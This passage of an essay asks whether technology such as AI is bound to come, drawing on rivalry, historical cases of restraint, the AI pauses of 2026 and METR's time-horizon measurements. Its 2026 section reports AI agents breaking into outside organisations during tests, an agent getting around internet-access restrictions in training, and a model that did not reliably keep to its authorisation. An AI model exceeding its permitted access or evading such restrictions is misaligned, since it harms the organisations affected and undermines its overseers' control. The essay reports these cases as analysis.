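Barnett and colleagues accept that people sometimes decide to do without a technology they have invented if it is easy to replace. They deny that this can happen when a technology brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, because countries that refuse it will fall behind countries that adopt it. People may delay or regulate such a technology, they write, but "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities".

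### How rivalry can do the choosing

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a mechanism that would produce this result. He calls it military–economic adaptationism. It doesn't require technology to have a logic of its own, only rivals who can harm each other:

1. Firms, armies and states make different choices about technology, for whatever reasons they like.
2. Some of those choices make a group richer or better armed than its rivals.
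3. Stronger groups conquer, outsell or outgrow weaker ones, and worried groups copy the stronger ones before that happens.
4. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the same technology, whatever they originally wanted.

Anyone who looked only at the surviving societies could easily conclude that the technology had been inevitable. Dafoe treats selection by rivalry as a special case of a wider theory in which societies select technologies on many grounds. Where rivalry is weak, societies can select by law, custom or taste, and can go on using different machines for a long time.

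The mechanism should work best when rivalry is intense, the advantage is large and quick, and nothing else does the same job. The size of the advantage matters a great deal. Suppose half the world's economy adopts a technology and grows by 3% a year, while the other half refuses it and grows by 2%. After a century, the refusers still produce 27% of world output. If the adopters grow by 10% a year instead, the refusers' share falls below 10% within 30 years. At 3% growth, people have several generations to change their minds or find an alternative.

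Japan is an example of what can happen when rivalry stops and then returns. Japanese armies used many guns in the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then kept the peace for about 250 years, controlled gun-making and admitted very few foreigners. People didn't give up guns entirely, but gunmakers had little reason to improve them. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived with a demand that Japan open its ports, and the government gave in the next year. By 1873 Japan was conscripting a modern army. The loss and return of rivalry explain both the long pause and its sudden end, though a pause of 250 years still matters to the people who live during it.

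In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for a similar pattern in how quickly nearly 160 countries took up twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. Countries adopted technology faster in periods when power was less concentrated in a few states. Their explanation is that new machines threaten established firms and workers, who press governments to keep the machines out, and governments tend to give in unless they fear other countries more. In 1931, for example, Stalin warned that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up.

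This supports the part of Dafoe's mechanism in which worried groups copy stronger ones. It is weaker evidence than its 90,000 observations suggest. The concentration of power is the same for every country in a given year and changes slowly, so two centuries contain only a few distinct balances of power. The evidence is also about the adoption of existing technologies, so it can't show that rivalry determines what people invent.

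### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Barnett and his co-authors call technologies with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities" the true test of human control, and nuclear weapons are their best example. Once one country had the bomb, its rivals had a very strong reason to want one. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

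Most countries have never built nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do, although many others have the money and skill. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave up in the 1960s. South Africa built six and had dismantled them by 1991. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

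Dafoe's mechanism can explain much of this. Germany and Japan have American protection, which partly substitutes for a bomb of their own. South Africa disarmed as the Cold War ended and the threats on its borders shrank. Sweden fits less well because it stayed outside NATO until 2024, though its leaders quietly expected Western help in a war. Ukraine's experience suggests that refusal can be dangerous. It handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory by 1996 in return for security promises, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. But Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so it is hard to know whether keeping the warheads would have protected it.

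The bomb is therefore good evidence that somebody will build a weapon this powerful, but much weaker evidence that every rival has to build one. The first claim may be enough for a forecast of superhuman AI, but a country deciding its own policy needs to know whether it has to build what its rivals build.

American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about thirty years after 1978. Costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many people against the industry. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and neither country's economy has collapsed under competition from the other.

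Barnett and his co-authors reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job at a similar price. This is a good reply, and it follows from Dafoe's mechanism. The case also shows that a substitute can meet rivals' needs without being better for people, since coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

### Cloned people and supersonic airliners

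Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, succeeding once in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys by the same basic method. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human being exists.

Barnett and his co-authors admit that this looks like a counterexample, but argue that too little time has passed. Cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, and cloned people would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage. Polo offers some support for this argument. A cloned horse can compete within a few years, and in 2016 the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major final riding six clones of the same mare. A cloned physicist would need at least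 twenty years of upbringing and education, and might choose a different career.

A patient government could still have decided that cloning a few thousand copies of its best scientists would be worth the wait, but none is known to have tried. The danger to the children and widespread moral disgust are probably part of the reason. Cloning therefore shows that people can refuse a technology for thirty years when its rewards are slow and uncertain, but we can't infer from it what they would do if the rewards came in two years.

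Supersonic airliners turned out not to give their owners the expected advantage. By 1971 Britain and France had flown Concorde, the Soviet Union had flown the Tupolev Tu-144, and Boeing was designing a larger rival with government money. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the market for aircraft if it abandoned the project. Opponents objected to the cost and to the sonic boom, the bang that people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and in 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land.

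Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing did very well out of the slower 747, so the United States lost almost nothing by dropping out of the race to build a supersonic airliner. A government that took its rivals' enthusiasm as proof of an advantage would have wasted a great deal of money.

Air forces kept their supersonic fighters, as the mechanism would predict, because a slow fighter can be fatal to its pilot. Supersonic airliners may still return. In 2025 President Trump ordered the US aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land, and several companies are developing new aircraft. If they succeed, the apparent refusal of supersonic airliners will have been a delay of half a century.

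### Delay, a change of direction, and refusal

Restraint in these cases can mean delay, a change of direction, or refusal. After a delay, people get much the same technology later. After a change of direction, they get similar benefits from something else or build the technology in a different form. After a refusal, they do without it indefinitely. Only refusal contradicts the claim that a technology is bound to come, but delay and a change of direction can matter just as much to the people affected.

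Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even when many contemporaries thought them inevitable. Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need much more analysis.

People show restraint only when they turn down a technology that would otherwise have been worth having. Electric cars were popular in American cities around 1900 and had nearly disappeared by the 1930s, but this wasn't restraint if drivers gave them up because the batteries held too little energy.

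Biological weapons come closer to that standard. In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's programme to develop them, and in 1972 many governments signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this in 1992. The United States did not lose the Cold War, even though it had given up a weapon that its main rival kept developing.

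The mechanism's defenders can again point to a substitute, since America had nuclear weapons. Germs are also slow, hard to aim and capable of infecting the army that releases them. And the Soviet programme shows that a ban without inspections can do little to stop a rival. Still, the case shows that a government can unilaterally refuse a weapon if it has another way to deter attack.

Genetic engineering is a clear example of delay. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to work out safety rules, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. By 1978 researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin, which went on sale in 1982. The pause delayed the research by a year or two without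 changing its direction, and gave biologists time to sort experiments by risk and agree on precautions.

### Could any case count against the claim?

Barnett and his co-authors give a sensible answer to each counterexample, but together their answers can explain away almost anything. If people do without a technology, the explanation can be that it had a substitute, that its advantage was too small, or that not enough time has passed.

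Drago makes this objection forcefully. He notes that the essay first presents invention as almost spontaneous once its prerequisites exist, then limits the claim to technologies that give a decisive advantage. If the test of a decisive advantage is whether someone developed the technology, no case can count against the theory.

The theory can be tested only if its defenders commit to predictions in advance. They could name a technology that several rivals are able to build, say how large its advantage would be and how soon it would appear, and list the possible substitutes. If no rival built it within twenty years of its becoming useful, they would be wrong. Barnett and his co-authors expect any country that rejects AI to fall far behind quickly. A country that rejected advanced AI and stayed competitive for decades would therefore be a counterexample, though they do not give a date by which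 the gap should become obvious.

Their own historical examples are of governments trying to stop *other* people from using a technology, which is slightly different from a society turning away from it. Catholic monarchies failed to control printing well enough to stop the growth of Protestantism, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and American controls on encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Even attempts of this kind can succeed for a long time. China kept the secret of making silk from reaching Europe for many centuries, until smugglers brought silkworm eggs to Constantinople around 550.

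Drago's own examples concern people who chose what to develop. Renewable energy was once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it because they wanted cleaner power. As manufacturers made more equipment, they learned to make it more cheaply, and renewable energy can now compete on price. (Drago writes that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but the figure is closer to a third.) This change of direction doesn't contradict Dafoe's mechanism, because rivalry still favours the cheapest source of power, and governments changed which source that would be.

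His other main example, the Apollo programme, is less helpful to him. The United States put people on the moon in 1969, years before any ordinary market would have paid for it. But rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the programme, and the last astronauts left the moon in December 1972, when the race had been won and the money was running out. Apollo shows that a government can bring a technology forward, though it is much weaker evidence on whether a government can hold one back.

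For AI, the argument depends on whether anything can substitute for machines that replace workers. Barnett and his co-authors compare a cleaner who has better tools with a robot that needs no cleaner. Even with better tools, someone has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that AI that only assists people will lose to AI that replaces them. Drago proposes AI trained on one person's knowledge and loyal to that person, along with powerful systems that each work in a narrow field. He expects demand for them to grow as people try to keep their place in the economy, and thinks sales would make them better and cheaper, as happened with solar panels.

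Drago is right that nobody has shown such tools must lose. But workers who have lost their incomes can't buy many tools, as he acknowledges, so the market for them could shrink just when people need them most. He also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing personal AI of this kind, while Mechanize has the opposite interest.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that humanity could never act as a single coordinated agent, though he grants that it does not do so now. A civilisation able to make and keep joint decisions could choose which technologies to develop. In practice, Kulveit expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that leaves humans with less power.

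Dafoe's mechanism depends on rivals being unable to bind each other, but governments have sometimes managed to do so. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Substitutes were also available, which made agreement much easier. Kulveit's argument requires coordination to work even when what everyone gives up is worth far more than those chemicals were.

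### The pauses of 2026

AI in 2026 nearly meets all of the mechanism's conditions. A few companies compete fiercely, a better model can attract customers within weeks, and nothing else does the same range of work. If Dafoe is right, companies should find it easy to pause briefly but very hard to stop while their rivals continue.

In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

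A series of accidents followed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted some outside evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.

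Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

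On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

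The US government declined to turn these pauses into a general slowdown. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which might make later coordination easier but doesn't limit what either country builds.

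OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was among the flagship models released in November, so the company had skipped a version without giving up on the series. Companies have also changed direction somewhat by reserving their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved customers. None of the leading companies refused to continue development.

This is roughly what Dafoe's mechanism predicts, but a company with no rivals would also pause for a few weeks if it found a fault, repaired it and started again. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI restarted because its safeguards were ready or because it was afraid of falling behind. Independent evaluators inside the company might be able to find out. A few months is also too short to show that companies could never agree to a longer halt.

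### Does believing in a race help to start one?

Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to race to develop a technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. A laboratory that races gets 2 points whatever the other does, and a laboratory that holds back while the other races gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the other will race is less than one in three. Someone who convinces both laboratories that a race is inevitable will therefore start one, and each will get 2 points instead of the 3 it would have gotten if both had held back.

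If the rewards change so that a laboratory gets 4 points for racing alone and 1 point if both race, racing earns more points whatever the other laboratory does, so beliefs about the other make no difference. Much of the disagreement about inevitability is about which of these two situations the AI companies are in. Vinge assumes the second when he argues that a ban merely lets someone else get there first. Amodei's proposal for a coordinated pace makes more sense in the first, or if inspections and penalties can change the rewards.

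A mistaken belief about a rival can have enormous effects, as it did with the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the bomb, feared that Germany would get there first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents showing that the German effort was far behind. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the work had momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

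Fisher and Severini think something similar could happen with AGI. People who consider AGI inevitable also tend to think that whoever builds it first will gain a huge advantage, so they feel immense pressure to be first. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. They recommend more doubt, which would give governments and companies room to make decisions. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much belief drives the race and how much ordinary profit does. A company that expected AI to stall well short of AGI could still spend billions on it to sell better software.

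Executives may encourage the belief that AGI is inevitable. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is ten times as long and heavily qualified. Barkett finds that both make AGI look like the next stage of history and give little weight to the decisions of companies and investors.

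Altman's essay moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age", and sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked". Amodei's essay says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could help it get there sooner. Altman and Amodei were in a commercial race, but Barkett notes that neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

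Barkett sometimes reads too much into a phrase. Amodei wrote that humanity was heading that way "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which is a real qualification. Barkett also makes the larger claim that the position of these companies pushes their leaders towards such language, but two essays are very little evidence for that. Amodei might have been responding to Altman, since the essays appeared within weeks of each other, and Barkett has no comparable company whose leader wrote differently. As Barkett acknowledges, the method can't show whether readers believed either essay. In his 2026 essay, Amodei also treats the pace of AI as something people can choose, but not whether to build it at all.

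Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found talk of inevitability well beyond the companies. They cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think this can lock a country in, because investments need returns and politicians have to keep their promises.

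Oldenburg and Papyshev's own comparison is less convincing. They examined one text each from people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, people who want to accelerate it, and critics of its present harms, and concluded that all three groups treat AI's course as predetermined. Yet by their own account, the text from those who fear destruction calls for governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and the text from the critics defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Someone can think the present course will probably lead to disaster without thinking that it is fixed.

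Drago suggests a more specific way for belief to speed up AI. He argues that money alone can't buy rapid progress, because very few people can do the most advanced work. Companies need to persuade talented engineers to join them, and an engineer with doubts may find it easier to accept a job if they believe the result will be the same either way. Drago compares Mechanize to Marx, who described revolution as a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person can consistently believe that something is coming and want it to come sooner. But if Drago is right about the shortage of talent, an engineer who turns down such a job slows that company down. Whether AI as a whole slows down depends on where the engineer goes instead.

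## How can progress be judged when research programmes pursue unrelated aims?

When an engineer leaves an AI company to work on batteries, AI research slows slightly and battery research speeds up slightly, but the total number of working engineers stays the same. Most figures for "technological progress" are also totals that combine work with different aims, so nobody can use them to tell how close research is to a particular goal.

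Suppose ten research programmes have unrelated aims, and each makes one unit of progress in a year. The total is ten units, but no single aim has advanced by more than one. Someone who counts all ten as progress towards a molecular assembler overestimates that progress tenfold if one of the programmes is trying to build an assembler, and by more if none is.

Programmes sometimes help each other, so a fairer sum weights each programme's gain by the share, from 0 to 1, that carries over to a particular goal. If ten programmes each gain one unit, and the weights are 1 for the programme with that goal and 0.05 for each of the other nine, the goal has gained 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 units. Anyone who uses the unweighted total of 10 assumes that every weight is 1.

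Even the weighted sum overstates progress if the goal depends on several capabilities at once. Suppose a machine needs both precision and speed, and the weaker of the two limits its performance. If precision is at level 5 and speed at level 1, doubling the precision doesn't make the machine work any better.

### What the usual figures count

A count of nanotechnology papers gives a study of sunscreen particles the same weight as a new mechanosynthetic reaction. Patent counts are no better, because companies take out many patents to block rivals and never make the product. Funding measures the money put into research, and as the American nanotechnology budget showed, that money may go to goals other than the one in question.

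Whether a measure is good evidence of progress depends on the goal. If chipmakers halved the size of their smallest parts, nobody would be any better at mechanosynthesis. Feature size is more useful for judging progress in AI, since developers train their models on the chips.

### A method

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by working through six steps:

1. State the goal so that everyone could recognise failure.
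2. List the capabilities the goal requires.
3. Find the bottleneck.
4. Measure progress on the bottleneck.
5. Credit other research only where someone can name a route from it to the goal.
6. Set dated milestones in advance.

A capability is a candidate for the bottleneck if it would still be in the way when all the others were perfect. If there are several candidates, the bottleneck is the one that will take longest to be ready, which isn't necessarily the one with the biggest gap. A capability that has to improve a thousandfold but doubles every year will be ready in ten years, while one that has to improve only threefold but gains 2% a year will take about 55.

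### How accurate would an assembler have to be?

The goal for the assembler might be for one machine, by 2045, to build ten objects chosen by outsiders, each from at least a million mechanically placed atoms, with nine out of ten copies perfect. DNA origami would not count, because thermal motion puts its parts together. Anyone who thinks it should count can state a different goal, but only before seeing the results.

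The machine would need stable designs, pure raw materials, enough reliable reactions, speed and accuracy. The accuracy requirement is easy to underestimate. Suppose a product takes n placements, each with the same independent chance p of going wrong, and nobody corrects the errors. The chance of a perfect product is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). For a million placements, this gives:

| Errors per placement | Perfect products |
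|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About one in 10⁴³⁴ |
| One in 100,000 | 0.0045% |
| One in a million | 37% |
| One in ten million | 90% |
| One in a hundred million | 99% |

At a placement accuracy of 99.9%, nobody would ever see a perfect product. For nine out of ten copies to be perfect, the error rate must be about one in ten million placements.

It would also take a long time to show that a machine was this accurate. If a machine makes n placements without an error, an observer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million placements without an error. At one placement a minute, that would take almost six years of continuous work.

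Error correction raises the share of products that come out perfect. Suppose a machine makes one error per thousand placements, but inspects each placement and redoes the bad ones. If the inspection misses one error in a thousand, about one placement in a million stays wrong, and 37% of products with a million placements are perfect. A second inspection, equally good and independent of the first, would raise this to 99.9%. Cells correct errors in a similar way when they copy DNA. The copying enzyme picks a wrong letter about once in 100,000, but it removes most of its own mistakes and other proteins repair most of the rest, which leaves roughly one error per billion letters.

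Detecting and repairing errors would be harder for an assembler. A worn tip might make a mistake and then fail to detect it because of the same wear. Removing a wrong atom from diamond also means breaking strong bonds without disturbing the neighbouring atoms, so each kind of repair needs its own reliable reaction.

The machine could instead build the product from 1,000 modules of 1,000 placements each, throwing away faulty modules. At one error per thousand placements, 37% of modules are perfect, so it would have to make about 2,700 to get 1,000 good ones, which is little waste compared with 10⁴³⁴ attempts. But the modules have to be testable without damage, and joining them adds about 1,000 more steps. If one join in a thousand fails, only 37% of the finished products will be perfect.

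Self-assembly corrects many errors without inspection. A DNA strand that settles in the wrong place usually binds weakly and soon falls off. If the right place is more stable by an energy E, the ratio of wrong to right bindings at equilibrium is e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an advantage of 17 kilojoules per mole gives about one error in a thousand, and 34 gives about one in a million. But the strands must be able to detach, because very strong binding traps mistakes.

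DNA origami also has fewer steps to get right. Each shape contains hundreds of thousands of atoms, but chemists have already joined them into about 200 short strands and one long one. If each short strand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up wrong, 82% of the shapes are perfect.

At present, the most useful measure of progress towards the assembler is how many bond-forming placements a team can make in a row on the same object. Accuracy is not yet the bottleneck, because nobody has built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Supporters could set dates for reaching ten, a thousand and a million placements. If they reach the first milestone five years late, they should move the later dates too, or explain why those steps have become easier.

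Research on a neighbouring problem should count as progress towards a goal only once someone names a route from one to the other. Kurzweil hopes to upload minds, and according to Soft Machines, his method depends on nanobots that travel through the bloodstream and read out the state of the brain. The fatty particles in covid vaccines are some progress towards delivery, but they don't read anything, and no one has yet named a route from them to uploading, so they don't count as progress towards it.

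### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The same method works for superhuman AI. Outsiders could choose 100 kinds of intellectual work beforehand, and the goal might be for AI systems to beat the best specialists on 90 of them in blind comparisons by an agreed date. The systems would need broad knowledge, reliability and good judgement about what to do, and they would have to learn unfamiliar jobs and finish long tasks.

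METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the last of these. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, reviews suspicious runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

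The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. AI agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for a success rate of p is

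h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For example, suppose the 50% horizon h is 16 hours and β is 1. The agent's 80% horizon is then four hours, and its 99% horizon is less than ten minutes. A company that needs an agent to be right nearly every time should therefore give little weight to the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

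AI models can finish much longer tasks than they used to, measured by the time a person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists these time horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

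These figures are precise enough to set a milestone. The horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year. If the trend holds, METR should measure a horizon of one working year around the middle of 2028. If no model has come close by the end of 2029, the trend has slowed a great deal.

### Why the longest horizons are hard to read

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Suppose β is 1 and the ten longest tasks in a test take 16 hours each. If a model solves seven of them, the formula gives a horizon of about 37 hours. If it solves eight, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it solves nine, 144 hours. A single task can more than double the estimate, and if the model solves all ten, the estimate has no upper limit.

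METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR could say only that its time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer tasks, which should help. But measuring how long a person takes to do a month-long task requires paying someone for a month, perhaps more than once. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR *estimated* the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Any error in those estimates directly affects the time horizon.

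ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the time horizons depend on the measured human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. METR suspects that its task lengths are too long, because its contractors know the project less well than a regular employee would. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

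A forecaster can be far surer of the trend than of what today's models can do. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which makes little difference to a forecast for 2028 but matters a lot to a manager deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job.

Successive doublings of an AI time horizon may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the impressive early growth came from moving through this easier range.

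### Where is AI's bottleneck?

Time horizons are useful for judging progress towards superhuman AI only if long, well-specified tasks are the bottleneck. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy. AI agents do worse on messier tasks. They also score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

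Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers. He points out that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or a penalty for mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. His conclusion goes too far, because AI has also been getting better at messier work, but he is right that the hours on the graph aren't hours of ordinary employment.

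In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to compare benchmark projections with AI's performance on real research tasks. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark projections are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. But even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three or four times too high.

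OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check of the trend. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to more than two hours, but an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% result also relies on extrapolating to much shorter tasks. Still, that result is consistent with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. If it is right, the agents' performance on hard tasks is improving faster than their reliability on easy ones.

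AI models' success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

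Judgement may therefore well be the bottleneck, but a score of zero useful evaluations can't show how fast models are improving, because a model could go from hopeless to nearly adequate without the score changing. Testers could learn more by asking how much work a person would need to do to make each evaluation usable.

For its report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

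However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has no confidence in its conclusion, which covers only the next 12 months. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index METR used consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could keep rising quickly while judgement limited progress on everything else.

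Other figures from the same report illustrate the effect of a bottleneck. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. But if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

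### When a sidetrack turns out to be essential

Following the rule about naming a route will sometimes mean giving too little credit. An observer who followed it in 1999 would have given video-game graphics no credit towards machine intelligence and missed the hardware that later made deep learning practical. Hall's argument that nobody can yet tell dead ends from essential detours is a fair objection to the method.

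The example of graphics processors doesn't show that every sidetrack deserves credit, because people remember the hardware that turned out to matter and forget the rest. A better way to weight sidetracks is to list all those that existed in a field 20 years ago, including the forgotten ones, and count how many have since helped with the goal. If three out of 100 did, each of today's sidetracks should get a weight of about 0.03. The ten programmes at the start then add up to 1 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.27 units of progress toward the goal.

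Forecasters should also keep their old estimates. When a route appears, they can give it more weight from that date on, but they shouldn't revise earlier estimates as if they had known about it all along. Otherwise, progress will appear in their records to have been heading steadily towards whatever happened.

### When the standard of success changes

Researchers can also change what they count as success. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a settled field share examples, methods and a sense of which problems are worth solving. After a revolution, they may judge their work by new standards. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought he had failed to explain gravity because he gave no mechanism for it. Later physicists stopped asking for one and treated attraction at a distance as a basic fact.

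Mody applies this to laboratories. Scientists purify, filter and model the part of the world they study, and as they change how they do this, they learn about different things. That makes it hard to compare progress in one period with progress in another. Nanotechnology also acquired some achievements by relabelling. For example, the chemists who made the first buckyballs were later counted among the field's pioneers.

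AI has lost achievements in the same way. Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, recalls that in the 1990s, as part of an AI project at Rutgers University, he wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a description of their instructions. People were already beginning to call such work "design automation" instead of AI, so a count of only what was still called AI would have missed it. The remedy is to define the goal by what a machine can do, whatever the field is called.

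Kuhn believed that science progresses in the sense that later theories are generally better at solving puzzles than earlier ones. But he compared science to evolution, which starts from simple beginnings and isn't heading for any particular end. On this view, steady improvement doesn't support the claim that research has a destination.

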